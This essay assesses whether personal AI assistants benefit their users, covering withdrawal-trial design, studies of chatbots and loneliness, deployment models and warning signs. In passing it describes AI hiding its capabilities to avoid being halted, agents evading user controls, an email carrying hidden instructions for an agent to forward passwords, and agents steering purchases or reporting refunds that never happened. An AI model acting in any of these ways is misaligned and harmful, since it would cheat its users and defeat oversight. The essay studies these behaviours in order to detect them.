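Many of an assistant's tasks have a natural end. A refund request is finished when the money arrives, whereas "save me as much as possible" has no end. A designer can favour the first kind of instruction, but the operator may still want unlimited revenue, even if every task it sells is small.

### Law, property and AI as a tool

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from their property under laws that they and AI both accept. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that people and AI both gain from continued trade. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade vanish as AI becomes independent, and that penalties deter AI only if they are large compared with what it can produce. If a law still bound AI after that, only another AI or a constraint built into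 the AI itself could enforce it. People would then depend on the enforcer's values.

An AI whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may halt its development even when both sides would have gained from continuing. In Mohseni's model, a binding commitment solves this problem, but people have to secure it while they can still stop the AI. A rule that halts AI only when it becomes too capable gives every capable system, even one that means well, a reason to hide its abilities.

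The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subordinate however capable it becomes, because people will set its goals. If he is right, the stronger party in the model is whoever controls the AI, and α is how much that party cares about everyone else. Users of Dots and Muse are already the weaker party in their relationships with OpenAI and Meta.

### Which ties can last

An assistant can be far more capable than its user and still serve her well if its operator needs satisfied customers. Its interests stop being tied to hers when the operator or the AI no longer needs what people provide, so an assessor should track that dependence separately from the assistant's capability.

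| What ties the assistant to its user | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Her fees, and her ability to take them elsewhere | Operators earn enough without individual customers |
| People's choice of which systems to repair or keep | AI can restore itself, even if less well than people can |
| Legal penalties | They become small compared with the gains from breaking the law, or the enforcer stops caring about users |
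| Her power to stop or correct the assistant | The assistant can get around her controls and has a reason to |
| The assistant's own values | An update changes them, or selection favours something else |

Fees, competition and human repair can tie an assistant's interests to its user's only while it needs people, so its values would eventually have to do this instead. Law and user control could last longer, but once an AI is fully independent, they too would depend on the values of either the assistant or whoever enforces them. Developers have to instil those values and test for them while people can still reject a bad version. The assistant's values already matter to a single user, because her fee gives her little leverage and she can't check most of what her assistant does.

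But one assistant's good values wouldn't be enough. In Mohseni's model, if any AI with resources cares too little, it outgrows the more generous ones, and the human share eventually falls to the baseline or below, no matter how much the others care. An assistant devoted to its user could still negotiate for her and warn her about scams, but it couldn't keep her supplied with energy or land if less caring systems had bought them up.

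## Testing a deployment: a worked assessment

While assistants still depend on people's money and attention, an assessor can test whether a particular assistant leaves its users better off. Biologists test a symbiont by comparing hosts that have it with similar hosts that don't, as Kamal's team did with ciliates and algae. The equivalent for an assistant is a trial in which some users, chosen at random, stop using it for a time.

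### A trial that takes the assistant away

A withdrawal trial shows how the assistant affects people who have already made it part of their lives. An assessor could instead give the assistant to new users and compare them with people on a waiting list, but that would show only how it affects beginners, and people who have never used AI are becoming hard to find.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, show that such a trial is practical. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest, as a comparison group, for one day. Asking both groups to stop made their experience of the trial more alike, which helps keep their dropout rates similar. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other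 devices.

For an agent that handles a user's accounts, the break should be longer, perhaps 12 weeks. The assessor would first give each user her calendar, passwords and a list of bills due. Otherwise she might miss a bill only because she lacked her records, and the assessor would mistake that for the effect of losing the assistant's help. People who rely on the assistant because of an illness or disability should be free to decline, though the results then wouldn't apply to them. A third group could switch to another assistant that takes no money from sellers, which would separate the value of this assistant from the value of having any assistant.

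| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Money | Bank records of savings and refunds, minus the fee and any purchases she regrets |
| Time | A diary for one week each month, including time spent supervising the assistant |
| Skill | A timed task without AI, such as disputing a bill, before and after the trial |
| Relationships | A loneliness questionnaire and the number of people she meets in person |
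| Considered satisfaction | Whether she would choose the assistant again, asked a month after the trial, once she has seen her other results |

Twelve weeks cover about three monthly bills. The assessor would treat the first four weeks as readjustment and compare the groups over the last eight. Some effects also take time to appear. In Zhao's trial, people who had stopped for two weeks felt more competent and independent than the comparison group, but the difference became clear only two weeks after the break ended.

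### How many users the trial needs

Researchers measure differences like these in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread between people. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth finding. The usual choices are z₁ = 1.96, which allows a 5% chance of a false finding, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

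Zhao and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which takes 175 people per group. They found a difference in loneliness of only 0.10, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Suppose an assessor wants to detect an effect of that size among people who actually stop.

| Step | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.10 | 1,568 |
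| Adjust for each person's starting score (correlation of 0.7 with the final one) | 800 |
| Allow for 20% who keep using the assistant anyway | 1,250 |
| Allow for 20% who drop out | 1,562 |

The trial needs about 3,100 people in two groups. The third step matters because participants who don't stop reduce the average difference to 0.08. If the assessor tests all five outcomes, a stricter significance threshold of 1% for each would guard against chance findings but require about 50% more people.

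Even this trial could miss a financial harm. Suppose steering costs each user $15 a month and monthly spending has a standard deviation of $400 across people. The difference is 0.0375 standard deviations, and the formula gives about 11,000 people per group before any adjustments. An audit that compares the assistant's choices with and without a commission would detect the steering far more easily. The trial is still necessary because an audit can't show whether the assistant's help outweighs the $15 loss.

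The average can also hide harm to a minority of users. If the tenth of users who delegate the most spending are at risk, this trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.32 or more among them. The assessor should name such groups in advance and recruit extra people from them.

Who agrees to take part matters as much as how many people do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers to do some of their tasks without AI. It found that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so its results probably understate how much AI speeds up their work. Zhao's trial likewise admitted only people who would stop for $40 a week. An assessor could offer different payments at random and check whether the people who need more money to stop also lose more when they do.

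### Why missing an assistant doesn't show that it helped

A user who demands $500 to give up her assistant may benefit from it greatly, or she may just be attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) separated benefit from attachment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and made the chatbot warmer or colder by directly changing the model's internal activity.

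People who used the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more of them wanted AI companionship in future. They didn't find these versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. This sadness grew over the month even with the colder versions, while people's sense that the AI understood them declined. So distress at losing an assistant can grow without a matching benefit.

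Tracking a user's time for several weeks after she stops using an assistant helps separate the loss of its help from the disruption of a broken habit. Suppose she spends one hour a week on paperwork with the assistant, six hours in the first week without it, and three hours a week from the sixth week on. The assistant was saving her two hours a week, not the five suggested by the first week. Even two hours may be an overestimate if she needed only an hour and a half a week before she ever had an assistant. Only a comparison with similar people who never used one could show that.

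Other people's assistants can also affect the result. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that when people each delegate in ways that suit them, the combined effect can be worse for everyone and hard to reverse. For example, if most customers use agents, a phone company may close its helpline. A user without an agent would then struggle, and the assistant would look helpful in the trial for solving a problem that assistants had helped to create.

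### What randomised trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

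People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more. The randomly assigned groups differed less. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

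It is also hard to tell cause from effect in surveys that follow people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly through less in-person contact. *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* (HMP Global Learning Network) describes an analysis of US survey data that found no evidence that regular AI use causes depression.

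Several trials have since included people without a companion chatbot, with mixed results:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, Replika had made no overall difference to their social health.
- In a two-week trial with 296 new university students, those who texted another student became less lonely, while a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).
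- Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 students the well-being app Flourish for six weeks. Those students reported better mood and less loneliness than students on a waiting list. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and people on a waiting list know they are missing out.

Zhao's trial is the closest to a test of everyday assistants, since 84% of its participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and saw more people in person. Their mood and working hours didn't change significantly. Some said they had turned to family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have asked AI for. Two weeks after the break, the people who answered a follow-up survey were still less lonely than the comparison group. The participants knew which group they were in, which may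 have affected their answers, and the trial didn't measure their finances or the quality of their work. The trial is good evidence of a small social harm, but it can't show whether the assistants did more harm than good overall.

How an assistant behaves also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

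Memory, which sets personal assistants apart from ordinary chatbots, has had smaller effects so far. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with and without personal information over five days and found that repeated use changed people's views of the AI more than personalisation did. But *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that after 20 minutes with a chatbot, people followed its advice slightly more often if it had their personal details, 78% of the time rather than 74%. People who got advice had no lasting gain in well-being over people who chatted with the AI about hobbies. An assistant that knows its user may therefore influence her more without benefiting her more.

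*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) contrasts with the studies of deskilling. In its trial of 211 undergraduates, students who could use AI while studying learned more than those who couldn't, and the students with AI mostly used it to explain concepts. Evidence on money is more limited. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports a projection that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending that economic models recommend. None of these studies tested an assistant that could access its user's bank account or spend their money.

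### Can information flow reveal a parasite?

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, propose looking at the information that passes between a person and an AI. They simulate a user who knows a lot or a little about a task, an AI system with a stronger or weaker model, and a user environment that is complex or simple. In each round the user sends a prompt and receives a reply, and these three states then change with probabilities that depend on one another. The user gradually learns which prompts work best.

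The researchers use three measures:

- Entropy is uncertainty about a state. It is 1 bit if two states are equally likely and about 0.47 bits if one of them occurs 90% of the time.
- Mutual information is how much knowing one party's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. If each state is equally common and the user's matches the AI's 90% of the time, it is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.
- Transfer entropy is how much one party's past helps to predict the other's next state, beyond what the other's own past reveals. It can be larger in one direction than in the other.

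In one simulation, the AI's behaviour became more predictable while the user's stayed uncertain. Measured by transfer entropy, the user strongly influenced the AI, which had little influence in return. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this parasitic because the AI gains information and the user learns almost nothing. But they had chosen settings that gave the AI very little influence on the user, so the simulation shows that the measure can detect a one-sided exchange, not how common such exchanges are with ChatGPT.

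To apply this to a real assistant, an assessor would have to turn months of records into a series of states, such as the kind of product the user chose each week and the kind the assistant recommended. Suppose the assistant's past recommendations leave 0.9 bits of uncertainty about its next one, and adding the user's past choices reduces this to 0.5, so the transfer from user to assistant is 0.4 bits. If the same calculation in the other direction gives 0.05 bits, the assistant is learning much more from the user than the user is from it.

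That wouldn't make it a parasite. An assistant that learns which hotels she likes and then books good ones takes in a lot of information and teaches her nothing, yet she benefits. An assistant that persuades her of something false strongly influences her, so the exchange would look more balanced. The simulated user receives a payoff, which stands for her satisfaction minus a cost, but the finding of parasitism is based only on the information measures. The model also doesn't include a comparison with life without the AI or an operator who earns money from the exchange. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they have not yet calibrated it with real data.

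Their account of how dependence grows is more useful. The more the user relies on the AI, the harder she finds it to get answers from the world herself, so she relies on it more. Testing how well she does without the AI would detect this directly.

### Three deployments compared

Until someone runs a withdrawal trial on an assistant, an assessor has to judge it by its structure. The table compares a free assistant funded by advertising, a subscription agent with access to the user's accounts, and an open-weight model that the user runs herself, with its memory stored on her own disk. Each question is listed with the biological mechanism behind it.

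| Question | Free, funded by ads | Subscription agent | Run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied? (transmission) | Weights and design that do well across all users | The same, while her memory stays with her account | Her memory passes only to her next model; developers choose the weights |
| Who pays? (partner fidelity feedback) | Advertisers | The user, and sellers if the operator takes commissions | The user, in equipment and time |
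| What can she penalise? (sanctions) | Very little, since her attention is worth little | Renewal, permissions and any paid extras | Her own copy, which costs the developer nothing |
| What is monitored? (host control) | Mostly ratings, return visits and ad results | Ratings and renewals, plus action logs and bank records if someone checks them | Only what she checks herself |
| Can she leave? (partner choice) | Easily, if she hasn't become attached | Yes, but she must reconnect her accounts and may lose some memory | Yes, with all her files |
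| Does it need her? (leverage) | It needs an audience, but hardly her in particular | It needs subscribers, and her fee is a small part of the total | No, and nobody else loses if she stops |

The free assistant gives its user the weakest protection. She can leave, but if she stays, its operator earns more from her attention than from her welfare. It may still be worth using for someone who asks it factual questions and gives it no access to her accounts, but she shouldn't let it shop for her.

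The subscription agent's operator has a clearer reason to keep her satisfied, but the agent's access to her accounts makes any failure more harmful. Whether the operator also takes commissions matters most here.

The model she runs herself looks safest on memory and exit, but she may do worse with it overall. In the earlier example, where help with paperwork was worth $60 a month, the user came out $40 ahead with an honest subscription and $25 ahead with one that steered her. Suppose her own system gives the same help but each month costs her $30 in equipment, $5 in electricity and two hours of upkeep, which she values at $20 an hour. The total is $75, so she is $15 a month worse off than she would be with no assistant. Nobody is exploiting her, but the arrangement harms her by the no-interaction baseline. It makes sense only if she values the extra privacy and control, or enjoys the upkeep.

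Security is also up to her. An email can contain hidden instructions for an agent to forward her passwords. A company can fix a weakness for all its customers in a day, while she has to hear about it and install the fix herself. Auditors are also unlikely to test her particular combination of model, software and memory.

She also depends on whoever trained or modified the model. Kirk's team made an open-weight model warmer or colder by changing its internal activity, and chose this method partly because users' instructions were less likely to override it. Someone who distributes a modified model could add a tendency in a similar way, and she wouldn't find it by reading the assistant's instructions or memory files.

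For most people who want an agent to handle their accounts, a subscription service that takes no money from sellers is the best of the three. A local model suits someone who can maintain it and has a strong need for privacy. A user can test an agent on herself by alternating months with and without it, though one person's results will be uncertain.

### Warning signs and false alarms

A relationship that starts well can deteriorate after an update or a change in the operator's income. The thresholds below are starting points that an assessor should adjust, because no trial has yet established them.

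| Warning sign | Threshold | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The assistant picks a seller at least 5 percentage points more often when a commission is at stake, over 2,000 requests of each kind | Prices or stock changed between the two sets |
| Invented success | More than 5% of the refunds it reports are missing from bank records after 60 days | Shops were slow or gave store credit |
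| Wanting it more but liking it less | The share of users with this pattern rises by 4 percentage points after an update | A busy season, such as the weeks before taxes are due |
| Lost skill | The user's unaided score falls by 10% on two tests a month apart | She chose to give up the skill, or the tests were harder |
| Less human contact | She meets 20% fewer people in person than in the same three months a year earlier | She moved house, fell ill or began working from home |
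| Harder exit | A practice move to another assistant takes over a day or loses 10% of her memory entries | The import removed duplicates |

The third threshold comes from Kirk's trial, in which 23% of participants became more attached to the AI while liking it less. This pattern is too common for a single user's case to prove much. Warmer versions of the AI increased it by roughly 4 percentage points compared with colder ones. To detect a rise from 23% to 27%, an operator would need to follow about 1,800 users of each version.

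The table omits hours of use because they are a poor guide to dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' self-reported dependence on AI didn't match time-based measures. Continued use can also be misleading. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

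If each of the six signs has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, and the signs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, but the chance of two or more is only about 3%. If one sign appears, the assessor should therefore check whether the innocent explanation in the table applies. If two appear together, the user should revoke the assistant's permission to spend money until the operator has explained them, and the operator should run a withdrawal trial before releasing that version to anyone else.
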